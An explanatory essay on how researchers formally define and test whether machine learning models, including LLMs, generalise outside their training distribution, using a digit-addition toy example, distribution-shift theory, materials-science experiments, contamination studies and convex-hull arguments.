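# Formal ways to state and test whether machine learning systems generalise outside their training distribution

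## The disagreement and the basic terms

Generalisation is a model's performance on cases it did not learn from. Textbook theory deals with new cases that come from the same source as the training examples. Much less is settled about cases from other sources, such as scans from a hospital with different equipment or a programming problem nobody has written about before. Researchers describe these cases as "outside the training distribution". Large language models (LLMs, systems that learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus) have become good at programming and mathematics, and people now disagree about whether they can generalise outside their training distribution at all. Researchers can state this question exactly using statistics, geometry or logic, but these versions of it are not all equivalent.

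Jeremy Howard discussed whether LLMs can extrapolate outside their training distribution in a March 2026 interview with Tim Scarfe, *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?* "The answer is no, they can't," he said, though he granted that they are good at combining things they remember in interesting ways. He added that the distribution is so big, and there are so many ways to interpolate within it, that nobody yet knows where the limits lie. Howard helped create ULMFiT, an early demonstration that a language model trained on general text could be adapted to a particular task with little additional training, and he estimates that a model now types about 90% of his code.

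Howard's reason comes from curve fitting. A curve fitted to points on a plane can go in some wild direction beyond the area the points cover, and he thinks a language model does the same in many more dimensions. This softens his "no" a little, because it means that such a model can go outside its training data, though not well. His main example is a C compiler, a program that turns C code into machine instructions, which Anthropic had its model Claude write in the language Rust. Howard counts this as interpolation because the training data contained many compilers and a lot of Rust. As further evidence, he notes that the new compiler repeats a design choice from LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, that LLVM's creator Chris Lattner now considers a mistake and has seen nowhere else.

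That is decent evidence of copying in one compiler, but it doesn't show much about what a model does when there is nothing to copy. Howard relies on his own research for that. Several times a day he sees a model go from very clever to "worse than stupid", and he concludes that he has moved outside its training data.

Readers who discussed the interview online objected to the word "outside". If a model combines features that each appeared in training but never together, and the result still counts as inside the distribution, then the inside covers everything anyone has written plus whatever can be assembled from it, and it is hard to name anything outside it. One reader added that you can look at any failure and decide that the model must have been outside the distribution, but this explains nothing unless you could have predicted the failure. As a rival predictor, the same reader proposed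 that models fail mostly when they lack context that the user could have given them. Others said that in a space with very many dimensions, nearly every new input is an extrapolation.

The mathematics of the following months did not help settle the disagreement. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews the 722 papers on 372 open problems that OpenAI released in October. One of those papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Before that, nobody could exclude zeros from a strip of any fixed width. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible, which sounds like Howard's recombination. But the mathematician Frank Calegari, quoted in the review, called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also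 getting RH" (the full Riemann hypothesis). Both descriptions can be true, so calling a proof a recombination does not show that it was within easy reach.

In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the full Riemann hypothesis as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that this was the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. The long-time sceptic Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, credits Alpöge's guidance, the proof checker Lean and its large library of formal mathematics. He doubts that the method carries over to fields where nobody can check answers so strictly, a claim about transfer that could be tested. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis,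 powers of two and the death machine*, reports that within a week of the news a fellow researcher told him AI lacks genuine creativity because no AI has come up with a *question* on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. Posing good questions may well be a separate ability, but a criterion introduced after the result cannot do much to settle what the result meant.

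### What the ordinary theory covers

A model here is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns an output $f(x)$. A loss $\ell$ measures how wrong an output is; the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The learner receives a training set of examples, each an input with its correct output $y$, and adjusts $f$ until the average loss on them is low. Evaluators then measure the loss on a test set, which the learner has not seen.

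The theory adds an assumption about where the examples come from. There is a probability distribution $P$, the training distribution, and every example is an independent draw from it. The support of $P$ is the set of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability. The risk of a model is its expected loss on a stated distribution, in this case $P$:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

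Nobody can compute this number in practice, because nobody has $P$ itself. What one can compute, as the lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) explains, is the average loss on a sample, the empirical risk $\hat{R}(f)$, which serves as a proxy. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives how good the proxy is for a single model that was fixed before anyone drew the sample. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over samples of $n$ examples,

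$$R_P(f) \le \hat{R}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Suppose a model gets 2% of 1,000 fresh test examples wrong, and we want 95% confidence, so $\delta = 0.05$. The square root term adds a margin of about 3.9 percentage points, so the risk is at most 5.9%. With 100,000 test examples, the margin shrinks to 0.4 percentage points.

The training set needs more care because the learner picks its function after seeing those examples. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the same data are then used both to fit the model and to estimate its error. The usual remedy is a bound that holds at once for every function in the hypothesis class (the set of functions the learner can choose from). If the class $\mathcal{H}$ is finite, $\ln(1/\delta)$ becomes $\ln(|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)$, so a learner with more functions to choose from needs more data for the same margin.

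This is ordinary generalisation, from a sample to fresh draws from the same distribution, and its theory is solid. But an input outside the support of $P$ has probability zero and contributes nothing to $R_P(f)$. Two functions that agree on the support and disagree everywhere else therefore have the same risk, and the same loss on any training or test set that $P$ can produce, so more data from $P$ cannot distinguish them.

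### Adding digits

For example, suppose we train a model to add two digits from 0 to 9. Of the 100 ordered pairs, we hold out the 25 in which both digits are 5 or more and train on the other 75, with each pair equally likely. Every digit still occurs in both positions in the training data, which includes 7 + 2 and 3 + 8 but not 7 + 8.

Ordinary addition, $f(a,b) = a+b$, fits the 75 pairs perfectly. So does

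$$g(a,b) = a + b - \max(0,a-4)\cdot\max(0,b-4)$$

The product is zero whenever either digit is 4 or less, so $g$ is plain addition on every training pair. On 7 + 8 it gives 15 − 3 × 4 = 3, and it is wrong on all 25 held-out pairs. A look-up table with the 75 training sums and zero in every other cell is also always correct on the training distribution.

The bound from the last section treats all of these alike. Let the hypothesis class be every table that assigns one of the 19 sums from 0 to 18 to each pair. Only the 75 training cells affect the risk, so the bound depends on $19^{75}$ distinct behaviours, a number whose logarithm is about 221. After 10,000 training draws without an error, the risk is below 11% with 95% confidence. This is very loose, since by then the learner will almost certainly have seen all 75 pairs. The bound ignores the other 25 cells. There are $19^{25}$ ways to fill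 them, roughly $10^{32}$, and only one matches addition.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one function over others that fit the training data equally well, and so it determines which filling the learner picks. Howard's wild curves result from one such bias, whereas a straight line fitted to points that lie on a line continues straight beyond them.

Real networks show the same freedom. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a follows a b. The researchers then gave the model openings such as "abaa", which break the ordering rule and so have probability zero in training, and checked whether it would still make the counts match. On openings eight letters long, it did so in 43.7% of cases,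 averaged over 20 training runs, against zero for an untrained network. They also trained two more models with an extra loss term, which rewarded matching counts on such openings in one model and penalised them in the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but scored very differently on these openings. The 43.7% therefore measures behaviour outside the support of the training distribution that could not have been predicted from the test loss.

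Almost no text has a probability of exactly zero, but the problem in the toy case largely remains when the probability is merely small. Suppose some kind of input turns up once in a million draws. Getting all such inputs wrong instead of right raises a model's risk by at most one millionth, and nine times in ten a test set of 100,000 examples will contain none of them. Reizinger and colleagues prove a version of this for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In the setting they study, with long enough prompts, they can take a distribution that has this ability and construct another that lacks it but fits the data almost equally well, with a difference as small as one likes.

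The 25 held-out pairs are a mild test, though even they are not uniform. Training sums run only from 0 to 13, so for 15 of the 25 pairs the correct answer is a number the model has never had to produce. Harder tests are easy to invent:

- 12 + 7, where one addend is above 9;
- 3 + 4 + 2, where every number is familiar but there is a third addend;
- III + IV, where the sum is a training sum in a new notation.

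A model trained only on the 75 pairs cannot know what "IV" stands for, so failure on the last item would show that it lacks information, not that it is unable to add. An LLM that has read about Roman numerals elsewhere may have that information. All of these tests lie outside the support of the training distribution, but using a single word for them leaves out most of what one would want to know.

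### Three demands on a vocabulary

**It must classify a test without using the score.** Given the training data and the test question, we should be able to say whether the question lies inside or outside the training distribution, or how far outside, before the model answers. Howard's phrase does not allow this because it can be read in two ways. Under the strict definition, 7 + 8 is outside because its probability is zero. If recombination counts as inside, 7 + 8 is inside because 7, 8 and the plus sign all occurred in the training data. Someone who chooses between these readings after seeing the model's answer can make any result fit their claim.

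**The vocabulary must predict success or failure.** The support does this badly because it sorts the pairs perfectly but rules out neither $f$ nor $g$. To give a definite prediction, a useful vocabulary must also include something about the learner, or about how the new inputs relate to the old ones.

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) asks for much the same in a narrower dispute. As of August 2026, nearly all the most famous problems that LLMs had solved were solved by counterexample, which might suggest that counterexamples suit them. Gowers argues that anyone proposing this theory must first decide what counts as a counterexample, then explain why LLMs would be good at finding them. The first step is harder than it looks. Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Formally, he refuted the statement that beyond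 every number there is an odd number that is not such a sum, by showing that some number has no such odd number beyond it. Yet nobody would call his theorem a counterexample. Gowers offers no crisp classification, but a category is useful if people can count what belongs to it. Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of the 372 results in the October release were counterexamples. The two tallies cover different sets of problems, so the October count doesn't refute the August pattern, but it does make that pattern a poor guide to what LLMs can prove.

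**Both sides must be able to apply the vocabulary.** Two people who disagree about LLMs should get the same classification from the same facts. They can do this for digit addition, because anyone can list the 75 pairs, but usually not for a commercial LLM, because its developer keeps most of the training data private. Judgements of similarity also depend on who is judging. Howard's view that the newly solved Erdős problems (from the long list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős) only needed "very closely related things" came second-hand from mathematicians, and other mathematicians might draw the line elsewhere. The vocabulary therefore has to rely on facts about the data that both people can check, or on assumptions about the data that both have accepted beforehand.

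## What "outside the training distribution" can mean

Under the standard definition, test data are out of distribution (OOD) if they come from a probability distribution other than the training distribution. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) gives the example of a translation program trained on United Nations documents. New UN documents are an in-distribution test, while requests from ordinary users are an OOD test if they differ statistically in any way, such as being more colloquial or using shorter sentences.

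This definition is easy to satisfy. In the digit-addition example, a test drawn from the 75 training pairs is OOD if 7 + 2 comes up twice as often as the others, yet a model that has memorised the 75 answers will score 100%. A test on the 25 held-out pairs is also OOD, and the same model will score zero on it. The definition is even less useful for LLMs. No test that anyone writes has exactly the distribution of an LLM's training text, so a single good test score would refute the claim that LLMs can't generalise out of distribution, and Howard can hardly have meant a claim that is so easy to refute.

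Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise this definition, which they call "difference-in-distribution". They warn that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data without realising that the progress holds only in limited cases. In its place they distinguish transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Taken in their plain sense, the names fit four different tests of our adding model:

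- transformed: training questions put through some change, such as a blurred scan of "7 + 2";
- related: questions from another source that has much in common with the first, such as sums copied from shop receipts;
- complement: whatever the training data left out, here the 25 held-out pairs;
- synthetic: inputs that somebody constructed artificially, such as "+ 4 + + 9".

A look-up table with a good scanner passes the first test, on blurred scans, but fails the third, on new pairs, so progress on blurred scans isn't evidence that a system can handle new pairs. Farquhar and Gal also provide a template for stating which shifts a study considers.

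Many papers use "OOD" for inputs a model should refuse rather than inputs it should get right. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs. Foxes and houses are OOD for it, and so are dogs of a breed missing from the training set. Only the dogs can test whether the classifier generalises, because they have a correct label, while neither label fits a fox or a house.

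### Which part of the distribution changes

The probability of an example is the probability of its input times the probability of its label given that input:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$$

Covariate shift changes only $P(x)$. The test set contains new inputs, or the old ones in new proportions, but the correct answer for each input stays the same. Mukhoti (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection*, gives the example of digitally corrupted photographs, where blurring a picture of a dog doesn't change its correct label. Concept shift changes $P(y\mid x)$, so the same input now has a different correct answer.

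Covariate shift is fairly harmless as long as the test stays within the support of the training distribution. Suppose a model adds correctly but cannot carry, so it fails on every sum of 10 or more. Twenty of the 75 training pairs have such a sum, which makes its risk on the training distribution 20/75, or about 27%. Now take a test distribution $Q$ in which half the questions need carrying. The risk there is 50%, and we can calculate it from training examples alone by giving each one a weight:

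$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

Each of the 20 carrying pairs has probability 1/40 under $Q$ and 1/75 under $P$, so it gets a weight of 1.875, which raises the pairs' combined share from 20/75 to 0.5. For the 25 held-out pairs, the weight is undefined because $P(x)$ is zero, and there are no training examples of them to reweight.

Concept shift occurs if the test switches to base eight, where 7 + 2 is written 11. A model that has learned decimal addition will answer 9. The question was in its training data, but the model will keep getting it wrong unless something in the prompt indicates the change of base.

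Researchers on OOD detection use "covariate shift" and "concept shift" in a different sense. In *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Calibration*, covariate shift is a change of style, such as from photographs to cartoons, and concept shift is a change of meaning, such as from dogs to cats. Replacing dogs with cats may not be concept shift in the statistical sense, because a picture of a cat would have had the label "cat" before the change too. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) calls the detection task "notoriously ill-defined". The type of shift also affects which methods work. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He) compared two ways of detecting unfamiliar text on 14 pairs of English datasets. Estimating how probable the text is worked better than using the classifier's confidence when the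 background of the text had shifted, but worse when the meaning had shifted.

### Why every guarantee needs an assumption

Suppose that, after a model has finished training, someone draws the "correct" answers to the 25 held-out pairs at random from the 19 possible sums. Whatever the model answers, it will get 25/19 of them right on average, or about 1.3. So will every other learner, including a table of zeros. For any particular model, there is also a set of answers on which it gets all 25 wrong. The "no free lunch" theorems use this reasoning to show that no learner does better than another on cases it hasn't seen, when results are averaged over every possible truth.

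Real sums are not random, so a learner whose inductive bias suits addition can do well on them, but it would do correspondingly badly on some other way of filling the 25 cells. Arjovsky concludes that there is "no general out of distribution machine" and that researchers should look for good assumptions. A good assumption is weak enough to hold in real problems but strong enough to help.

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, state one such assumption exactly. They consider a set of domains, each with its own distribution, such as photographs, paintings and clip art of the same kinds of object. The learner trains on some of these domains and is judged on the domain, out of all of them, where it does worst. A feature $\phi$ is any number computed from the input, such as how red an image is. The paper uses a distance between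 probability distributions to define two properties of a feature. Its variation $\mathcal{V}$ is the largest distance between its distributions in any two domains, comparing only examples with the same label. Its informativeness is the distance between its distributions for two different labels, measured in the domain where they are closest and averaged over all pairs of labels.

The assumption is that an informative feature which is stable across the training domains will also be reasonably stable across the others. An expansion function $s$ specifies how stable. It is increasing, it is never below $x$, and $s(x)$ goes to zero as $x$ does, with $s(0)=0$. An OOD problem is learnable if there is an expansion function $s$ and a threshold $\delta$ such that every feature with informativeness of at least $\delta$ in the training domains satisfies

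$$\mathcal{V}(\phi, \text{all domains}) \le s\big(\mathcal{V}(\phi, \text{training domains})\big)$$

If all the domains have the same distribution, the expansion function can be $s(x)=x$. Ye and colleagues contrast this with a task about images of the digits 0 and 1. In the training domains, every 0 has a red background and every 1 a blue one, and in the other domains the colours are swapped. Let the distance be total variation, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Colour has informativeness 1 and variation 0 in training, but its variation across all domains is 1. The definition would require $s(0)\ge 1$, which no expansion function satisfies, so the problem is unlearnable. That seems right, since nobody could tell from the training data whether the task was about shapes or colours.

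A milder version shows that a learnable problem may come with only a weak guarantee. Suppose 90% of zeros are red in one training domain, 80% in another and 10% in the unseen domain, with the proportions reversed for ones. Colour then has a variation of 0.1 across the training domains and 0.8 across all domains. The problem can still count as learnable, but for any threshold that admits colour, $s(0.1)$ must be at least 0.8.

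This matters because the guarantee depends on $s$. Ye and colleagues prove that the extra loss on the worst unseen domain shrinks to zero as the variation of the model's features does. For a model whose final layer is linear, the bound is proportional to $s$ of that variation, and they construct problems where the extra loss cannot be much smaller than this. The bound is therefore almost uninformative when $s$ is steep.

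They then looked for an expansion function in real data, using Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles. They trained thousands of networks, which gave them about 2 million features. No expansion function fitted with $\delta=0$, because some uninformative features were stable in the training styles but varied in the unseen one. One did fit when $\delta$ was 0.15 or above. They needed data from the unseen style to draw this function, so anyone who has only the training domains must assume it. Choosing models for low variation as well as high accuracy, a rule of thumb based on the theory, raised OOD accuracy by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points on three benchmarks.

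#### Causal invariance

Causality offers a reason to expect some features to stay stable. If a new environment changes the inputs but leaves alone the mechanism that produces the label, a predictor that correctly uses the label's causes stays correct. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, describes chest X-rays from two hospitals. One of them took high-resolution scans mostly of higher-risk patients, so fine image texture goes with disease there but not at the other. Invariant risk minimisation, a training method that Arjovsky helped develop, tries to exclude such features. It splits the model into a representation $\phi$ and a classifier $w$ on top, and minimises the total risk over the training environments under one constraint. If $R^e$ is the risk in environment $e$, no other classifier $v$ on the same representation may do better than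 $w$ in any of them:

$$R^e(w\circ\phi)\le R^e(v\circ\phi)\quad\text{whatever } v \text{ and } e \text{ we pick}$$

A classifier that relied on texture would need different weights in the two hospitals, so it would violate the constraint.

Fokoué argues that any learner with an out-of-distribution (OOD) guarantee must encode causal structure in some way. His theorem assumes a structural causal model, which is a set of equations giving each variable in terms of its causes, and assumes that the label's equation stays the same in new environments. The training environments must also be diverse enough to expose features whose relation to the label changes. In the proof, he counts any feature with a stable relation to the label as causal, so it is nearly true by definition that non-causal features fail in some environment.

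Even if all of this holds, it doesn't solve digit addition. Both digits are causes of the sum, and the rule never changes. But the first section's function $g$ uses exactly these two causes and fits the training data as perfectly as real addition does, yet it is wrong on all 25 held-out pairs. Knowing the causes helps a learner choose which inputs to rely on, but it doesn't determine the output for values absent from training.

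The experiments are not very encouraging either. Ye and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 45,900 models in which no special OOD algorithm clearly beat ordinary training when researchers selected models in the usual way. Lynch, *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, describes a dataset from which the researchers removed every source of spurious correlation they could think of. Classifiers still did worse out of distribution, so spurious correlations can't be the whole explanation, though they probably explain more than average scores suggest. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports large, coherent groups of OOD images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. In one case, models were trained on wildlife camera images from three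 locations and tested on images from a fourth, and the average hid the effect of cues such as daylight.

### Seven hundred OOD tasks in materials science

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, checked how hard OOD tests really are. They used three databases with about 76,000, 146,000 and a million materials. For each task, they held out one group of materials, trained models on the rest and tested them on the held-out group. A group could be every material containing a given element, every material with an element from a given row or column of the periodic table, or every crystal with a given kind of symmetry. After excluding groups with fewer than 200 test materials, they had more than 700 tasks. Their models ranged from simple ensembles of decision trees to ALIGNN, a neural network that works on the graph of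 atoms and bonds, and an LLM-based model that reads descriptions of crystals.

Most of the tasks were easy. Li and colleagues score predictions of formation energy, a basic measure of a material's stability, by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average. On the middle-sized database, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 on 85% of the tasks with a missing element, and boosted trees did so on 68%. When the missing group was one of the finest symmetry classes, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 on every task. The models failed badly mainly when the missing element was a nonmetal, especially hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen.

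To see why, Li and colleagues examined the models' internal representations of materials, which are long lists of numbers. They compressed these lists to two dimensions and estimated the density of training materials around each test material. A test material is "representationally" OOD if few training materials lie near it, whereas all 700 tasks are OOD in the ordinary statistical sense.

| Left out of training | Test materials in regions the training data covered |
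|---|---|
| Fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
| Materials with five or more elements | 92% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
| Oxygen | 13% |
| Hydrogen | 13% |

For oxygen, $R^2$ was close to 0 outside the covered regions but above 0.9 for some materials inside them. Li and colleagues found that the error on materials with five or more elements was lower than on a random test set, though earlier researchers had presented success on these materials as an emergent ability of large neural networks. More training data helped on such well-covered tasks, but not on the hard ones. With hydrogen left out, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million materials made the error about five times as large.

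This is good evidence that a test can look new to a chemist and still be interpolation for the model. Coverage by the training data also predicts failure better than the OOD label does, and measuring it doesn't require the test answers. But coverage depends on the representation. The LLM-based model did well on ordinary tests but came last on most of the missing-element tasks. Li and colleagues suspect that this is because it treats each element as a separate text token, whereas the other models describe elements by properties such as electronegativity. If they are right, a missing element can lie among familiar ones in the other models' representations but be a meaningless new symbol to the LLM-based model. The density threshold is also a choice, and density matches error only on average. Whether a model fails also depends on the score used. ALIGNN overestimated the energies of hydrogen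 compounds, but its predictions still had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values.

### When outsiders cannot inspect the training data

Materials researchers can inspect their training set, but outsiders studying a commercial LLM usually can't, and its training set covers much of the internet. The best evidence on how close a test is to such a corpus therefore comes from models whose training data is public.

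The obvious way to check whether a test question was in the training data is to search the corpus for it, and developers routinely remove documents that share a long run of words with a benchmark. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) describes a graded version of this check. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the method finds the longest stretch of text immediately before it that also occurs in the corpus, and predicts the token from counts of what came next there. It then computes the rank correlation between these predictions and the LLM's own. A high correlation means that the LLM's output follows the statistics of its training text. A low correlation is harder to interpret, because the LLM may have reasoned its way to the answer or the corpus may have contained the same solution in different words.

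The second possibility is common. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the data of the open model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", training items that are enough to teach the solution to a test item, however different the wording. They turned a random 1% of the pretraining data and all the later training data into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, then had an LLM judge the closest matches to each test problem. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 75.9% of the competition problems from CodeForces. Together, the standard filters removed only 0.57% of the duplicate pairs for MBPP and 10.87% for CodeForces.

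Training on these duplicates can raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on synthetic duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the other. At a realistic rate of 4 duplicates per 10,000 training items, accuracy on the half without duplicates still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on the non-duplicates with the most similar embeddings made almost no difference. So comparing embeddings is a good way to find possible duplicates, but the similarity itself isn't what raises scores. The search for duplicates covered only a small sample of the pretraining data, and it would miss a solution that the model could put together from several documents, none of which is enough alone.

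**Influence estimates** approximate how much a model's output would change if a given document had counted for more or less in training. Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, computed them for two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, over 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining text. Each factual question mostly had its own set of influential documents. In simple mathematics, a document often had a similar influence on many questions of the same type, and the top documents often demonstrated the procedure in formulae or code. This counts against the idea that models simply retrieve the answers to such problems. But the 2.5 billion tokens are only a sample of the pretraining text, so the most important document may be missing. A document can also be influential because it is generally useful, so influence doesn't measure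 how close a document is to the question.

**Word frequency.** Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compare a benchmark with a corpus by word counts alone. If $Q(w)$ and $P(w)$ are the frequencies of a word $w$ in the benchmark and the corpus, their measure is the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_w Q(w)\log_2 P(w)$$

which is lower when the corpus often uses the benchmark's words. They trained models of three sizes from scratch on four corpora, and on each of ten benchmarks a lower cross-entropy went with higher accuracy. Since the corpora also differ in genre and quality, Kim and colleagues call this link associational. They followed it up within single corpora by keeping only the documents that best matched seven target benchmarks. In one corpus, accuracy on the targets rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit of cross-entropy removed, while the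 average on four other benchmarks showed no trend.

That is impressive for such a crude measure, but word counts ignore the order of the words and the relation between question and answer. In digit addition, each digit from 0 to 4 has a frequency of 2/15 across the 75 training pairs, and each digit from 5 to 9 has a frequency of 1/15. The training questions therefore have a cross-entropy of 3.24 bits per digit and the held-out questions 3.91, so the held-out questions count as further away, as we would expect. But a test using only the digits 0 to 4 has 2.91 bits, so it counts as closer to the training distribution than the training questions themselves, even if the test is in base five, where 3 + 4 is 12.

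All of these measures require the training corpus or a large sample of it. For a closed model, people who disagree can substitute a public corpus, but they have to agree that it resembles the real one.

### A boundary or a distance

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by making the training data themselves. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), each task applies a sequence of transformations to a short string. One transformation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPL into NCCY, and another moves the first letter to the end, turning NCCY into CCYN. A test is in distribution if training included the same transformations in the same sequence, and OOD if training included none of those transformations. Two intermediate grades cover new compositions and sequences only partly familiar from training.

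In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 suggests replacing such grades with a continuous spectrum of how far a model can extrapolate correctly from what it has seen. LLMs can handle misspelt questions and completely new phrasings, and often coding requests that combine familiar things, so there is no obvious place to draw a line. A spectrum suits LLMs better than a yes-or-no question because almost every long prompt is, strictly speaking, new.

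A spectrum requires a measure of distance, however, and different measures give different results. If distance is the numerical difference between inputs, 5 + 5 is one step from the nearest training pair and 9 + 9 is five steps away. The errors of the function $g$ grow with this distance, from 1 to 25. If distance is the number of characters that must be changed, all 25 held-out pairs are equally close, since changing one digit is enough to turn any of them into a training pair. The look-up table fails on all 25 pairs, so its failures do not depend on their numerical distance from the training data.

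Using probability as the distance doesn't avoid the choice. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) warns that a region without samples need not have a low probability density. In a standard bell curve in 100 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, yet nearly all samples lie about 10 units away, and the chance of one falling within 5 units is less than one in a trillion. A point at the centre would get a higher density than any training example while being far from all of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that being far away in a network's internal feature space is also not the same as being OOD. A network trained to separate cats from dogs learns features for that task, and something quite unlike either animal can have similar features.

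Defining "outside" by the support of the training distribution requires no choice of distance, but it predicts very little. Someone who claims that LLMs fail "far" from their training data has to specify how to encode the inputs and how to measure the distance between them, and these choices may change which tests count as far.

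## Interpolation and extrapolation as positions relative to the data

"Interpolation" has two meanings in machine learning. A model interpolates its training data if it fits every example exactly, so that the training loss is zero. It interpolates at a new input if that input lies between the training examples, and it extrapolates if the input lies beyond them. Neither kind implies the other. A straight line fitted to scattered points may touch none of them, yet people use it to predict values in between. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021) point out in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* that neural networks can fit images with random labels almost perfectly. These networks then do no better than guessing on new images.

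Howard's picture of a curve that goes wild beyond its points is about position, not fit. To make position exact for inputs with more than one coordinate, researchers usually use the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the data. A new input $x$ lies in the hull of the training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ if it is a weighted average of them:

$$x=\sum_i \lambda_i x_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i \lambda_i=1$$

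On a line, the convex hull of the data runs from the smallest value to the largest. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The definition uses neither the labels nor the model's outputs, so two people who encode the same data in the same way must agree on which inputs are inside.

### Digit addition in three codings

Suppose we code 5 + 8 as the point (5, 8). The hull of the 75 training pairs is then a square with one corner cut off along the line from (9, 4) to (4, 9), where the digits sum to 13. The point (5, 8) is on this line, because it equals 0.2 × (9, 4) + 0.8 × (4, 9), so 5 + 8 counts as interpolation. No weighted average of training pairs has a sum above 13, so 7 + 8 counts as extrapolation. Of the 25 held-out pairs, 10 are in the hull and 15 are outside.

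A common alternative is one-hot coding, which gives each digit ten entries, all 0 except for a 1 in the position that indicates the digit. To get the code for 5 + 8 as a weighted average, we would have to put all the weight on pairs that start with 5 and end with 8, and the only such pair is 5 + 8 itself, which is not in the training data. The same is true of the other 24 held-out pairs, so none of them is in the hull. Even if 1 + 1 were the only pair held out, it would still count as extrapolation.

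We could also read the two digits as one number, so that 5 + 8 becomes 58. The training inputs then run from 0 to 94, and 20 of the 25 held-out pairs fall within that range. The number of held-out pairs within the training range has gone from 10 to 0 to 20, although the questions are the same. Choosing the coding that the model receives may not settle which count to use, because a neural network recodes its input at every layer.

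Even with the coding fixed, knowing whether a pair lies inside the hull doesn't help much in predicting whether a function will be right on it. With digits coded as numbers, the function $g$ from the first section is wrong on all 10 held-out pairs inside the hull (it gives 9 for 5 + 8), while ordinary addition is right on all 15 outside.

### Why almost every new image is outside the hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that interpolation in the hull sense almost never happens with more than 100 dimensions. They first ask how many random training points it takes before a new point from the same distribution is likely to land in their hull. In two dimensions, ten points from a Gaussian distribution give an even chance. In seven dimensions it takes about 250, according to Ruis, who reproduces the simulations in a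 blog post of the same name.

For points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions, Balestriero and colleagues give a threshold of $2^{d/2}/d$ sample points, which they credit to Bárány and Füredi. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of the sample tends to 1 if the sample is larger than this and to 0 if it is smaller. For 100 dimensions, the threshold is about $1.1\times10^{13}$ points.

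That figure seems to be far too low. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) proves that the threshold for a ball is roughly $d^{d/2}$, or $10^{100}$ points in 100 dimensions. For Gaussian points it is roughly $e^{d/2}$, or $5\times10^{21}$. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) quotes a threshold of about $2.14^d$, or $10^{33}$, for a cube. These are limits for large $d$, so they give only a rough size at 100. The lower formula probably gives the number of points one can draw before any of them falls inside the hull of the others. If anything, the correction strengthens the argument, since the larger samples would be even harder to collect.

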